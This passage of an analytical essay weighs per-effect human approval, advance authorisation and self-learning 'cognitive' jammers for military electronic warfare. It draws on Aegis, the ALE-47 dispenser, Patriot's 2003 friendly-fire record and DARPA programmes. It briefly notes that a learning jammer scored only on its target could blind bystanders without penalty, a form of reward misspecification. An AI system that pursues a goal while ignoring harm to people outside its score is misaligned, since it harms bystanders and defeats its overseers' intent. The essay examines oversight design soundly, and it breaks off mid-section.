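Human Rights Watch and the ICRC write about weapons in general, so their arguments only partly apply to jammers and decoys. In a review of the 2023 directive written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch preferred the word "control" to "judgment" because control includes both the mental judgement and the physical act. Requiring both fits well with having a person approve each effect, and the worry about accountability applies to a jammer as much as to a missile. The moral objection to machines that kill people is much weaker for a decoy over empty sea. Human Rights Watch also conceded in the review that an exception for local defence against incoming equipment "may be legitimate".

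The ICRC's legal argument concerns "attacks", which treaty law defines as acts of violence. According to the Lieber Institute's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting*, this definition covers at least operations reasonably expected to cause death, injury or physical damage, including incidental harm. Lawyers have traditionally not counted the jamming of radio or television broadcasts, because it is not expected to cause physical harm. The argument could therefore extend to jamming that will foreseeably cause a crash, but probably not to jamming that only interrupts a broadcast.

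Whether the effect is lethal matters less. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the expert group that negotiates on autonomous weapons in Geneva, covers weapons used only to damage objects. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that many delegations wanted to drop the word "lethal", partly because humanitarian law doesn't distinguish weapons by lethality.

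Even for attacks, the ICRC asks for a demanding form of advance authorisation rather than a person's approval of every strike. It wants commanders to establish before activation that any strike the system could make would be lawful, with tight limits on targets, area and duration, and with effective supervision. According to a UN transcript of the Geneva talks, Türkiye's delegate said that references to human judgement and control should not be read as requiring direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

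### What the crew should see

A person who sees only the prompt "missile radar: jam?" has little basis for a decision. Annett and Giordano want operators to be able to question an output and understand how the system produced it, and Braga and colleagues would attach a chain of evidence to every recommendation. For the unknown coastal signal, a screen that met these demands might show the following.

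| Item | What the crew might see | What it allows them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Probably a missile battery's radar | Understand the suspected threat |
| Confidence | Moderate, from a brief signal | Avoid treating a guess as an identification |
| Alternatives | Friendly warship, fishing boat | Check a chart or make a radio call |
| Evidence | One library match, no second sensor | See what could change the answer |
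| Proposed effect | Jam this emitter until the aircraft has passed | Know what they are approving and when it ends |
| Expected side effects | The harbour may lose its radar picture | Weigh the harm to others |
| Other responses | Turn away, release a decoy, wait | Choose something milder |

The screen should show side effects because they can occur even when the label is correct. Human Rights Watch made a similar criticism of the 2023 directive, whose revised definition of an "unintended engagement" seemed to cover force against the wrong target but not unplanned damage to civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the department had meant to broaden the definition.

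The crew also need to know roughly how good the data behind the label are. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* proposes a tool that would rate the data behind uncrewed aircraft, including ones for electronic warfare, and show commanders how much risk they are accepting. A similar rating could show the transport crew that the emitter library is out of date for this coast.

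A crew under pressure may have time to read only a line or two of this. Designers might do best to put the most likely harmless alternative and the worst side effect beside the label, since those are the most likely reasons to refuse.

### What counts as consent, and what silence means

*Principles into Practice* points out that "in the loop" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies the loop, which could be anything from high-level strategy to a real-time task. A general who approved the mission could be described as in the loop. Approval per effect needs a narrower test, in which a person with the authority to approve an identified effect does so deliberately, after a chance to refuse it. Selecting automatic mode before take-off fails this test, and so does a single approval for every radar of one type. If the software changes its label or proposed response while the crew are deciding,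 it should issue a new approval request. Braga and colleagues also propose tracing every instruction to an authenticated source in the chain of command and logging it.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the system should have no effect outside itself. A countdown that ends in jamming unless someone objects would not count as approval. Braga and colleagues require human approval but don't specify what happens if it never comes. While the system waits, it could keep listening, update the label, repeat the warning or pass the request to another authorised person. Annett and Giordano (2025) want warnings to be early and noticeable enough for someone to respond before the consequences occur.

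Stopping a jamming transmission should be easier than starting one. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) describes a human in the loop as having complete control to start or stop the automation. This suggests that the crew should be able to end a transmission with one action, and that it should end automatically when their approval expires.

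The no-answer rule could be fatal if the crew are injured or busy with another emergency when a missile approaches. Supporters can accept that risk or make an exception and let the dispenser release decoys without the crew's approval, which means authorising that class of effect in advance.

### When approval becomes routine

The crew may approve every effect and still leave the decision to the software. By the time they look at the screen, the software has selected a signal, labelled it and ranked one response first. Annett and Giordano acknowledge in *Losing the Loop* that such ranking and framing partly determine the decision, and that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. After forty correct labels, a crew have good reason to expect the next one to be correct. If they approve the response out of habit, the log will record the name of a responsible person, but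 nobody will have considered the context or whether to hold back. This objection weakens all three arguments for approval.

Annett and Giordano reply in the essay's second part that better design can prevent this, because the mechanisms that cause people to disengage are identifiable. They consider passive monitoring insufficient and want enforced reviews, mandatory human checkpoints at a defined threshold of escalation, and decision logs that others can audit. The Geneva draft similarly calls for understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Braga and colleagues propose measuring how often people override the agent and how long they take to approve.

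Experiments are needed to determine whether these proposals would help people catch more errors. The override rate is also hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that the crew have stopped checking. Trainers could tell the difference by inserting wrong labels into exercises and counting how many the crew reject.

The checkpoints create a harder problem for this view, because people can review carefully only if they have few requests. A checkpoint reserved for serious escalation protects the crew's attention by letting lesser effects go ahead without approval, so someone must decide beforehand which effects those are.

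## The case for authorising automatic responses in advance

If some effects may begin without a person approving each one, a commander has to choose those effects beforehand. Supporters of advance authorisation argue that a human still makes the decision, but does so earlier, when there is time to consider it properly, and that a person still supervises the system and can stop it.

The transport aircraft shows why authorising responses in advance might be an improvement. Its pilot may have to judge an unfamiliar radar in a few seconds from one line of text. The evening before, the commander's staff had a chart of the harbour, the restricted frequency list, a lawyer and the latest intelligence on the missile battery. They could ask which civilian radars resemble the battery's, and whether jamming might provoke the other side. If they then allow the aircraft to release decoys automatically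 against approaching missiles, along one stretch of coast until noon, they have made a considered decision.

The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds "is not exercising judgment", and often only adds a human signature to the machine's choice. The essay leaves responsibility with the commander, because employing an autonomous system is employing a weapon. If a response authorised in advance turned out to be a mistake, investigators would find a permission showing who gave it, why, and within what limits. That would tell them less than a careful approval of the individual response, but more than an approval given out of habit.

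Commanders have long given people this kind of permission. Submarine captains often cannot communicate with headquarters, so they have to act on their superiors' intent, as the Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command Sea and Command Veto* describes. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, a column on defence technology, extends the idea to machines and argues that a commander can delegate control while keeping command. Its examples range from letting a machine search a defined area for the enemy to letting it destroy targets in an area with no civilians. The comparison with submarines is imperfect because a dispenser, unlike a captain, cannot notice when its orders no longer make sense, so its written limits have to cover situations that a captain could be left to judge.

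### Decoy dispensers

The AN/ALE-47 dispenser is the most familiar precedent in electronic warfare. BAE Systems says that more than 4,000 systems carry it.

On the CH-47 helicopter, people make their decisions at two times. Before the flight, the user programs a Mission Data File, which is stored in the dispenser's central processor, according to *TM 1-1520-240-10*. The responses can cover one threat or several at once, according to a second Army manual, *TM 55-1520-240-23-10*. During the flight, the crew set the mode switch to automatic, after which nobody has to decide on each release.

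The crew can prevent further releases by moving the switch back to manual or standby. Their own release buttons still work in automatic mode, so they can respond by hand if the detector misses a missile that somebody sees through the window.

A switch setting can easily remain in place after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. *CMS* describes automatic mode as a consent that the pilot gives once, though the guide appears to be for a flight simulator and is therefore weak evidence about real aircraft. One press cancels the consent and immediately stops automatic releases. But if the pilot only switches to manual, the consent remains in force, and once the pilot returns to automatic, releases resume at the next detected threat. A pilot who had forgotten the earlier consent might be surprised by these releases.

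Crews may also decline to use automatic responses that have been authorised. *AN/ALE-47*, an older text about replacing the previous dispenser, lists winning operators' confidence among the difficulties, because operators had learned to expect limited and unreliable equipment.

### Ships that can defend themselves

Warships use more elaborate rules. Aegis, a US Navy combat system, connects a ship's radar to its missiles and can detect an object and fire a missile at it without human intervention. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Navy commander Christi Montgomery (2019) explains how crews set this up. Before a deployment, operators obtain the characteristics of likely threats in the region. They then write "doctrine statements", if-then rules based on an object's position, speed, direction and identity, and on its reply to an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft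 can answer. The crew should update the rules when the ship moves to another region.

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, refers to the same practice of entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select automated reactions. It also requires manuals to cover automatic and semi-automatic modes for electronic countermeasures. Shipboard electronic warfare can therefore work this way, but the specification does not show how often captains allow it.

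The captain also gives written permission to people. The tactical action officer runs the fight from the ship's combat centre, and *Battle Orders*, from a course for Navy commanders, advises captains to write down how much latitude that officer has to release weapons. It also recommends pre-planned responses because they help a ship that has to move quickly from peace to combat.

Aegis is a weaker precedent for advance authorisation than its design suggests, because the Navy deliberately interrupts the automated sequence for human input before a missile launch. Crews write this interruption into the doctrine statements, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the launchers.

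| System | Decided beforehand | Decided at the time | What people can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-47 dispenser in automatic mode | Programmed responses and mode | Nothing for that release | Later releases |
| Aegis, as its design allows | Doctrine statements | Nothing, unless a supervisor intervenes | An engagement, if the supervisor is quick enough |
| Aegis, as the Navy uses it | Doctrine statements | Whether to launch | Everything before the launch |

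Montgomery identified two reasons for the break from interviews with operators. Officers believe the decision to use lethal force belongs to the captain, and they do not trust the system enough to let it fire. They distrust it partly because the radar can show objects that do not exist or miss ones that do, especially near a coast, and partly because operators do not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact.

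She argues that relying on this human break becomes more dangerous as rival powers deploy supersonic anti-ship missiles. Her paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which a destroyer has less than five seconds left by the time its crew sound the alarm, and the switch is set to prevent a launch. The example is not evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows how withholding permission could leave a crew too little time to respond.

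The armed forces automate flares more readily than missiles, which makes sense because a missile launched by mistake can kill people and start a war, while a flare released by mistake is only wasted. The consequences of mistaken jamming fall somewhere between the two. The record of dispensers therefore supports automatic decoys much better than it supports automatic jamming, even where the directive's exemption for supervised defence would cover both.

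### What the permission must say

"Automatic mode approved" is too vague to be a useful authorisation. For the transport aircraft, a commander would have to decide at least six things.

| Limit | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of effect | Decoys only | A commander who accepts a wasted flare has not accepted a harbour without radar |
| Threat class | Missiles that the detector reports as approaching | It determines which mistakes can start an effect |
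| Place | One stretch of coast | The staff have checked for friendly and civilian users only there |
| Duration | Until noon | Ships arrive, units move and intelligence goes out of date |
| Supervising person | The co-pilot | Each crew member may otherwise assume that another is watching |
| Stop order | Anyone on board may stop releases; only the commander may restore the permission | A change of mode could otherwise revive a permission that somebody had withdrawn |

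The threat class is probably the hardest of the six to write. A radar signal of a certain type shows only that someone has switched on such a radar, perhaps to check the weather or train a new crew. A missile approaching the aircraft leaves much less doubt about intent. Permission to respond to the missile is therefore narrower than permission to respond to the radar, even if both apply to the same battery.

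Annett and Giordano want people at every level of command to be able to intervene in, redirect or terminate an action. For a jammer, the authorisation would have to specify whether a stop order ends the current transmission or only prevents the next one. It should also specify what the supervisor does if the stop order arrives while a missile is still approaching.

A commander can delegate only the authority that the rules of engagement grant at that level, and so cannot choose a mode to authorise jamming that a higher headquarters has reserved for itself.

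The wording also has to make sense to the person who signs it. A Naval Postgraduate School presentation on maritime robots calls for orders that legally culpable people can understand and robots can carry out reliably. This can be hard, as with Aegis, where each doctrine statement is a plain conditional but crews still struggle to predict how the statements will work together. A short permission with broad exclusions may be safer than dozens of detailed ones. Equipment on the aircraft could check some limits, such as place and time, without help from the crew.

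### Supervising a system as it starts to fail

The supervisor's job is fairly easy when the equipment either works or visibly stops. Automation is more dangerous when it compensates for a growing problem until it suddenly cannot. Cowen and Williams call such automation brittle and give the example of an uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller. The control system adds engine power to hold the boat's position, so an operator who sees only the position would think all was well.

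Their remedy is graceful degradation. The system reduces its automation as conditions worsen, and clearly warns the operator what it is compensating for and how fast the problem is growing. They also want operators trained to read these warnings. On the transport aircraft, a receiver that had lost a sensor might first warn the crew that its labels had become less reliable, then release decoys only with their approval, and finally provide only labels.

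The dispenser already has a crude version of the last step. If its central processor fails, a bypass mode lets the crew release decoys by hand, according to Symetrics Industries. This keeps some protection but returns the work to the crew when they may have little time for it. An authorisation should therefore specify how far the automation may step down before the aircraft has to leave the area.

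The remedy works only for faults that the equipment can detect. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a critical paper on autonomous weapons, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, and that neither operators nor current systems reliably notice. A classifier that was not trained on the local fishing fleet's radars may mislabel them with high confidence, and nothing would then cause the system to issue a warning or step down.

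ARI also argues that supervision "collapses" in realistic conditions because people have too little time and trust the machine too much. If so, the commander should judge an authorisation as though nobody will stop the first few effects, and treat the supervisor as a way to limit the damage after that.

### How much support the idea has

To varying degrees, military writers and manufacturers prefer supervising automated responses to approving each one. In *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, distributed by Real Clear Wire, Schwencke (2026) describes the preference for a human on the loop as "more than a normative one". Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, offers a framework for deciding when, where and how to use lethal autonomous weapons, and an advance authorisation sets these kinds of limits. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024)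 argues for weapons with two modes, one of them fully autonomous, so that commanders can reserve full automation for suitable conditions.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US representatives at the Geneva talks in March 2026 declined to accept fixed thresholds for human control. That position leaves room for advance authorisation without requiring the limits that would make it safe.

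In an essay published by NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Cowen and Williams give cautious support to automatic responses. Unless there is almost no time to respond, they prefer "management by consent", in which a person actively agrees to an action, to "management by exception", in which the system proceeds unless a person objects. They also consider a human in the loop mandatory during testing, training and early service. Their argument would justify automatically releasing decoys against a missile seconds away, but it gives little support to automatically jamming a coastal radar that the crew have been watching for five minutes.

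BAE Systems, a vendor with a commercial interest in the answer, places what it calls autonomy-enabled electronic warfare products in the "human on the loop" category on its page about them, and denies that they are autonomous weapons. But Directive 3000.09 can class a weapon as autonomous even if a human supervises it, and the "human on the loop" label does not specify how long the supervisor has to intervene.

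Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of Epirus, which sells directed-energy weapons against drones, would go further. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that he wants people to begin in the loop, but eventually only to start the loop and then stand outside it. If the person outside can no longer stop the system, they provide little of the supervision that advance authorisation is supposed to include.

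### Cases that the commander did not foresee

A commander who authorises an automatic response in advance has not seen the signal that will trigger it. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC raised this problem for autonomous weapons in general, according to Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*. Civilians may enter the area, or the weapon may meet a situation nobody anticipated, and he asked how anyone could limit what they could not predict.

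Supporters reply that they can keep the gap small by authorising narrow classes of response for short periods. Existing practice lends this some support. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention only within narrow limits, using parameters that a person has set in advance.

The US Army's Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 are a hard case for this reply. Montgomery describes the Patriot as running automatically under human supervision, against a known and limited type of threat. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would have made sense during heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The system misidentified some of those aircraft as incoming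 missiles. Three friendly-fire incidents followed, two of which killed coalition personnel. In the third, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, blamed poor performance by the system that identifies friendly aircraft, a lack of shared information about the airspace, and the way the Army had adapted Patriot's procedures and software for Iraq. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

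The authorised class was already narrow in Iraq. Ballistic missiles are a much more specific target than "hostile radars", but that limit did not protect an aircraft that the software misclassified. Narrowing the class helps only if the system can tell what belongs in it, and this remains true with an AI classifier. Breaking Defense contrasts older weapons that react to a single input, such as a radar signature, with newer ones that combine sensors to interpret their surroundings. The newer weapons may recognise more, but their errors are harder for a commander to list in advance.

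Short durations do more to answer the objection, since they limit how many unexpected situations can arise and how much can change after the commander signs. A transport aircraft that takes twenty minutes to pass a harbour will encounter far fewer unfamiliar emitters than a battery that stays in place for weeks. But a short permission does not correct an error that the commander started with. If the staff never learned that the local ferry's radar resembles the battery's, the danger is present from the first minute.

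Patriot's record suggests that an authorisation should also lapse after the first suspected mistake, until a person has reviewed it. After Patriot's first fatal mistake, the Army opened an investigation but left the batteries in the supervised automatic mode, because the threat had not changed and the risk of another incident seemed low. It did not tell operators to stop using the fully automatic modes until after the third incident. This rule would have forced that decision earlier, but it might also let an opponent switch off the defence by provoking a mistake, so the commander would need a reduced mode to fall back on.

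Narrow limits also exclude some real threats. The missile may come from beyond the authorised stretch of coast, or just after the authorisation expires at noon, and the crew would then have to approve each decoy themselves. The staff also cannot prepare a response to a radar that nobody has catalogued, and the responses already in the dispenser's data file may not work against it, even if they are lawful and well tested.

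## The case for letting systems choose and adapt their responses

Advocates of cognitive electronic warfare want to let equipment work out its own response to an uncatalogued radar during the flight. Karen Haigh, a leading advocate, is an AI researcher who specialises in small devices with little computing power and co-wrote a textbook on cognitive electronic warfare. On the podcast From the Crows' Nest in March 2026, Haigh defined a cognitive system as one that understands and predicts the spectrum, makes decisions directed at a goal and learns from its own actions, "with minimal human supervision". By including minimal supervision in the definition, Haigh takes a position on human authority as well as on engineering.

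### Why a stored library may not be enough

In past decades, when troops met a signal missing from the library, they took their evidence to a laboratory, and engineers programmed a countermeasure months later, a BAE Systems director explained in C4ISRNET's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016). That delay was tolerable when a radar's signals depended on its hardware, but the owner of a digital radar may need only new software to change its signals. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, expects future radars to adapt their transmissions to what they sense.

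The US Air Force has a standing organisation that turns intelligence about enemy emitters into updates for its aircraft. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) write in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a study by the research institute RAND, that the threats now require much faster updates than this organisation was designed to deliver. One remedy is to speed up the work on the ground. In a 2020 article discussed in The War Zone's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Could Revolutionize How America Wages War With Radio Waves*, Air Force Major John Casey expected that AI-assisted analysis would eventually allow new countermeasures to reach aircraft within minutes or seconds. Specialists might still check a countermeasure before use, but the aircraft would need a working link to receive it.

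Haigh doubts that people can keep up at all. In a 2022 episode of *From the Crows' Nest*, she said that some emitters can change in less than a millisecond, and that people can optimise only two or three things at once, while a software-controlled radio has thousands of possible settings. She thought the biggest problem was dependence on known emitters. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, a set of slides for engineers, Haigh (2026) adds that a rare radar mode may kill someone before anybody has observed it twice, so a system may have to learn from one example.

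The transport aircraft shows why this view is attractive. Suppose the missile battery's owners changed its software last night, and the aircraft's receiver now detects a signal it can't identify. If the crew must approve each response, they have no suitable response to approve. If a commander authorised the stored responses in advance, the aircraft can use them immediately, but they may not work. A system that could try something, detect that it failed and try something else would give the crew a chance they otherwise lack.

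### How the loop works

A cognitive jammer works in a loop rather than looking up a prepared response. It observes the signals around it and estimates what each emitter is doing. It then generalises from known cases to predict how well each available response would work, including responses it has never tried in these conditions. It transmits the response that best serves a goal people have given it and observes how the emitter reacts. If the result differs from the prediction, the software updates its model, which may change its next choice.

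The update at the end separates a cognitive system from what Haigh calls an adaptive one. On From the Crows' Nest, she compared the adaptive kind to a thermostat, which responds to the temperature but never changes its rule for responding. An adaptive jammer in this sense can adjust to conditions its makers anticipated, but it can't learn about a new kind of radar.

A system can learn during a mission without inventing signals. Haigh described a range in 2026, from software that picks from perhaps ten stored signals to software that builds a new one almost bit by bit. The difference matters to whoever has to give permission, because a jammer that only picks from tested responses could learn which of the ten works against an unfamiliar radar without transmitting anything untested.

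| How the system responds | What it does about an unfamiliar radar | What a commander can inspect beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up an exact match | Nothing useful, or the wrong thing | Each response and what triggers it |
| Learns which listed response works | Tries listed responses and records the results | Each response, but not which one the system will choose |
| Composes a new response | Builds one from what it has observed | The goal, the limits and the test record |

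The Strategy Optimiser, which Haigh helped build at the research company BBN, learns during a mission how to keep a radio network working through interference and jamming. One part makes quick decisions, while another learns how well each countermeasure performs. Haigh and Andrusenko report that it did well even when it began with no training data, and Haigh has said that it was eventually fielded, on hardware from 1998. This is good evidence that machines can learn in the field on modest equipment. But the Strategy Optimiser protects its own side's communications, and it can check its success fairly directly by whether messages get through. A jammer aimed at someone else's radar rarely has such clear feedback.

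### Approving a goal and its limits

A commander who authorises automatic flares can find out beforehand what the dispenser will release. If a jammer generates its response in flight, the commander cannot examine that response in advance and can approve only a goal, such as preventing a radar from tracking the aircraft, and some limits on how the jammer may achieve it.

Limits on place and duration carry over fairly well from ordinary advance authorisation. So does the restricted frequency list, since software can check a signal against it even if it composed that signal a moment ago. The threat class is much harder to define. Authorising responses only to catalogued radars excludes the unknown ones that people want a learning system to handle. But an authorisation for "unknown radars" covers every radar that specialists left out of the library, which on this coast might include those on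 fishing boats.

The commander could require evidence from the radar's behaviour, such as signs that it is following the aircraft. This would narrow the permission but not make it safe, because software would still have to judge that behaviour and could misjudge it.

Engineers also need to define the goal carefully, because many learning systems adjust their behaviour to raise a score, called a reward. If the score depends only on whether the radar loses the aircraft, blinding the harbour does not lower it. Engineers can deduct points for side effects, but they have to anticipate them before the flight and give the system some way to detect them.

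A system may need to transmit in order to learn. According to C4ISRNET, Werner Dahm, then chair of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, told reporters that a truly cognitive system stimulates the opponent's equipment, examines what comes back and tries a few signals until it finds one that works. Because each trial is an electronic-warfare effect, a commander who permits this kind of learning permits experiments on an emitter whose identity may be uncertain, which adds to the risk of escalation outside open hostilities.

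A system could compose a response and still wait for a person to start it. DARPA wanted Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), its programme for jamming unfamiliar radars, to learn automatically but also to take commands from human operators and give them feedback, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012). Casey likewise expected the technology to help operators first and only later become part of strike aircraft.

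The failure of stored libraries is therefore a good argument for composing new responses, but it doesn't show that the machine must also be allowed to start them. Advocates would also need to show that people are too slow. Haigh makes this claim in a lecture abstract, arguing that these systems cannot wait until after the mission to learn and cannot learn under human supervision. Even if she is right, a crew could compromise by approving the first transmission against an emitter and letting the system adjust the signal until that approval expires. A person would then choose the target, and the machine would handle changes too fast for a person to follow.

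### What DARPA and industry have demonstrated

In 2012, DARPA sought bids for Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), a project to enable aircraft to pick out an unknown radar among hostile, friendly and neutral signals, deduce the threat it posed, create and transmit a countermeasure, and assess the result from the radar's behaviour. BAE Systems reported that in the second phase it had characterised and countered advanced threats in closed-loop tests, in which the simulated threat reacts to the jammer. The company planned to test the technology next against the most advanced radars in the US inventory, according to Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*. In November 2016, Defense One's *EW defense moves closer to reality* reported that DARPA had awarded the company another $13.3 million for the third phase. DARPA's public summary lists ARC's aims but gives no results.

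More is public about a sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, which worked on jamming radio communications. DARPA's *BLADE* describes a shift from developing countermeasures by hand in a laboratory to developing them in the field, and lists the programme as complete. In 2016, Lockheed Martin engineers flew the software for several hours in a modified light aircraft at a government test site. The system detected, characterised and jammed test signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links while more than 25 government representatives watched. This account comes from the company's own announcement, carried in RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016). The announcement gives no failure rate and does not mention whether anyone approved individual transmissions.

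According to the announcement, the system countered new threats in "minutes, not months". That is much faster than the laboratory process and supports the case for learning in the field. It gives less support to removing the crew, because if the software needed minutes to produce a response, they might have time to look at it before it was used.

Paul Tilghman, who managed both DARPA programmes, said in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* in 2017 that the technology would be available in five to ten years. He thought it could be fully autonomous "within the right constrained profile". He also thought a bad decision would do little harm, because the system was not lethal and could correct itself almost immediately. However, stopping a transmission would not undo harm it had already caused, such as a fishing boat running aground.

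The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists from outside the government, studied the same problem in 2016. Dahm said its study assumed that forces could no longer count on knowing an opponent's signals, or the right response to them, in advance. This supports Haigh's diagnosis. But Dahm also called full cognition the "Holy Grail" and the hardest thing to achieve. He said relatively simple adaptability brought a surprising amount of benefit and was realistic on the Air Force's timescale. If so, much of the military gain may be achievable without the form of autonomy that is hardest to authorise.

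Progress since then seems uneven. A photo caption in Shephard Media's November 2022 article *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* put cognitive airborne jammers at least ten years away, well beyond Tilghman's forecast. In 2026 Haigh said on From the Crows' Nest that engineers were working hard on characterising the environment but doing "much, much less" on decision-making. Classified work may be further along.

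The most recent public demonstration is a flight test that L3Harris (2026), a US defence manufacturer, and the software company Shield AI announced on 16 July. It followed a simulated test in February, after which L3Harris promised live flights with real radio emitters. In the flight test, several uncrewed aircraft detected and characterised unknown threats and shared the data through an L3Harris network called DiSCO. Shield AI's Hivemind software, on board a Green Wolf drone, then sent the aircraft that followed through a safe zone without human input.

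The companies call this autonomous electronic warfare, and the Green Wolf did carry electronic-attack equipment. However, the only response their release describes is a change of route to fly around a radar, which is one of the mildest automatic effects. The release also doesn't report that the software learned from the result or invented a response, and it gives no count of trials or errors. The test is reasonable evidence that software can turn a picture of the spectrum into movement without an operator, but not that a drone chose to jam something.

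Press coverage can blur this difference. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, reported the rerouting correctly but added that the combination could in theory also carry out an electronic attack. Claims that jammers already in service start attacks without permission go further, and are best treated as unverified because neither DARPA's descriptions of its programmes nor the companies' account of the 2026 flight supports them.

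### Testing a system that will change

Testers normally certify the product they have examined, but a system that learns in flight may behave differently by the time it lands. *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, explains why the usual methods fall short. Testers can't try every situation because there are too many. They can't safely generalise from a sample either, because they may not know which factors matter, and a small change in conditions may produce a large change in behaviour. Adding software to monitor the system during operation creates new interactions that also need testing.

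Tate adds that testers would also have to predict how a system that keeps learning in service might change. He proposes an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is dependable enough for a defined use, with evidence for each step. This suits a limited authorisation, since the argument has to include where and how commanders may use the system.

Recorded signals are less useful for testing a jammer than for testing a classifier. Testers can play recordings to a classifier and count its mistakes, but once a jammer responds, the real emitter would have reacted and the rest of the recording no longer applies, so testers need a simulated or real opponent that responds. Haigh wants thousands of cheap, simplified trials and a handful of realistic ones, but in 2022 she told From the Crows' Nest that "we have nothing like that right now". Radar was especially difficult because the hardware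 is expensive and a test may need many copies of it.

Haigh's main reply is that testers should validate the learning process instead of the model it has produced so far. Haigh and Andrusenko recommend ablation tests, in which testers train the system on some of the known conditions and then test it on all of them, including those they withheld. They repeat this for every possible selection. Six types of radar give a manageable 64 training sets, counting the empty one, but twenty types give more than a million, so testers would probably have to use a sample. Haigh would add a creative opposing team to invent situations that the system can't handle.

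These tests could show whether a system copes with surprise in general, which a conventional accuracy score cannot. But the testers already know the withheld radars, and a truly new radar may differ in ways that none of those do. The tests also mainly measure whether the system learns to succeed. Haigh lists twelve goals for evaluating learning, among them accuracy, learning rate and the ability to judge its own confidence, but none concerns harm to bystanders or whether the system stays within what it is permitted to do. Testers could add such measures, and a commander would need them before approving a goal and letting the system choose how to achieve it.

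To limit how much the system changes, Haigh also suggests that engineers train a large neural network before the mission and then freeze all but a small final part, which learns in flight. This makes learning from one example practical on a small computer. It may also make testing easier, because most of the system stays as it was tested, although even a small change to the final part can still alter which response the system picks.

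The Pentagon has not settled on a testing method. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government testers guidance on AI in general, but presents it as the current consensus in a fast-changing field.

### Whether a response worked

A jammer can learn from its actions only if it can tell what effect they had. Suppose an aircraft jams an unknown radar and the radar's signal disappears. The jamming may have worked, or the radar's crew may have switched it off for another reason or turned it towards another aircraft. If the software credits the jamming, it may repeat a useless response when a missile is on its way. Learning from one example makes this mistake more likely, because a single result can't show whether the jamming caused the change.

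Haigh accepts much of this. On *From the Crows' Nest* in 2026, she said that systems can measure some effects directly but have to infer others, and that nobody knows for certain that a defence against a missile has worked until the missile falls into the sea. But she said engineers have long experience of making such inferences well. She also attributed part of the difficulty to inadequate real-time monitoring by forces, which more sensors could improve.

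An opponent may try to mislead the system by pretending that the jamming succeeded. Haigh concedes that nobody can rule out manipulation. She proposes varied training data and checks on the source and credibility of information. These should make deception harder, but an opponent who knows that the system learns still has a reason to try to mislead it.

Better feedback about the target would not help the system detect its effects on bystanders. The loop compares the target's behaviour with the prediction, and a fishing boat that loses its radar picture may not produce any signal the jammer monitors. The system would then record a success and become more likely to repeat the response. A person might miss the effect too, but the crew might see the boat or hear its call on the radio.

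### The Kalman filter as a precedent

Haigh thinks much of the resistance comes from treating AI as new. According to Shephard Media, she complained in 2022 that too many people are inclined to say "we will never let AI make decisions in the field", and answered that the Kalman filter, which engineers have trusted for decades, is a form of machine learning.

A Kalman filter estimates something that sensors measure imperfectly, such as the distance to an aircraft. It predicts the next value and then corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives. In the simplest case, the calculation is:

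new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K is the prediction's variance (a measure of uncertainty) divided by the sum of the prediction's and the measurement's variances. If the filter predicts 100 km, the radar measures 104 km, and the measurement's variance is three times the prediction's, then K is 1/4 and the new estimate is 101 km. The filter repeats this with every measurement, and nobody approves the individual corrections.

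The comparison with the Kalman filter is a good argument against a blanket ban on equipment adjusting itself during a mission, because military equipment already does so. It is a weaker argument for allowing a jammer to compose its own attacks. The filter corrects itself by a fixed rule, and engineers can calculate how large its errors should be if their assumptions about the sensors hold. By Haigh's own distinction, an ordinary Kalman filter seems closer to the thermostat than to a cognitive system. It also produces an estimate, which is closer to an advisory label than to an effect such as jamming.

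## Whether human approval fits the time available and catches errors

Requiring approval can fail because a crew member may not have time to decide before the response stops being useful, or may have plenty of time and still approve the machine's mistake. Better sensors and faster displays can give the crew member more time, but they don't help someone who still agrees with a wrong label after thinking for a full minute.

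### A time budget for the transport aircraft

A response to a threat helps only if it takes effect within some warning time, counted from the first detectable signal. The software spends part of that time classifying the signal and displaying the result, and the equipment needs a little more to start the response. The person gets what remains:

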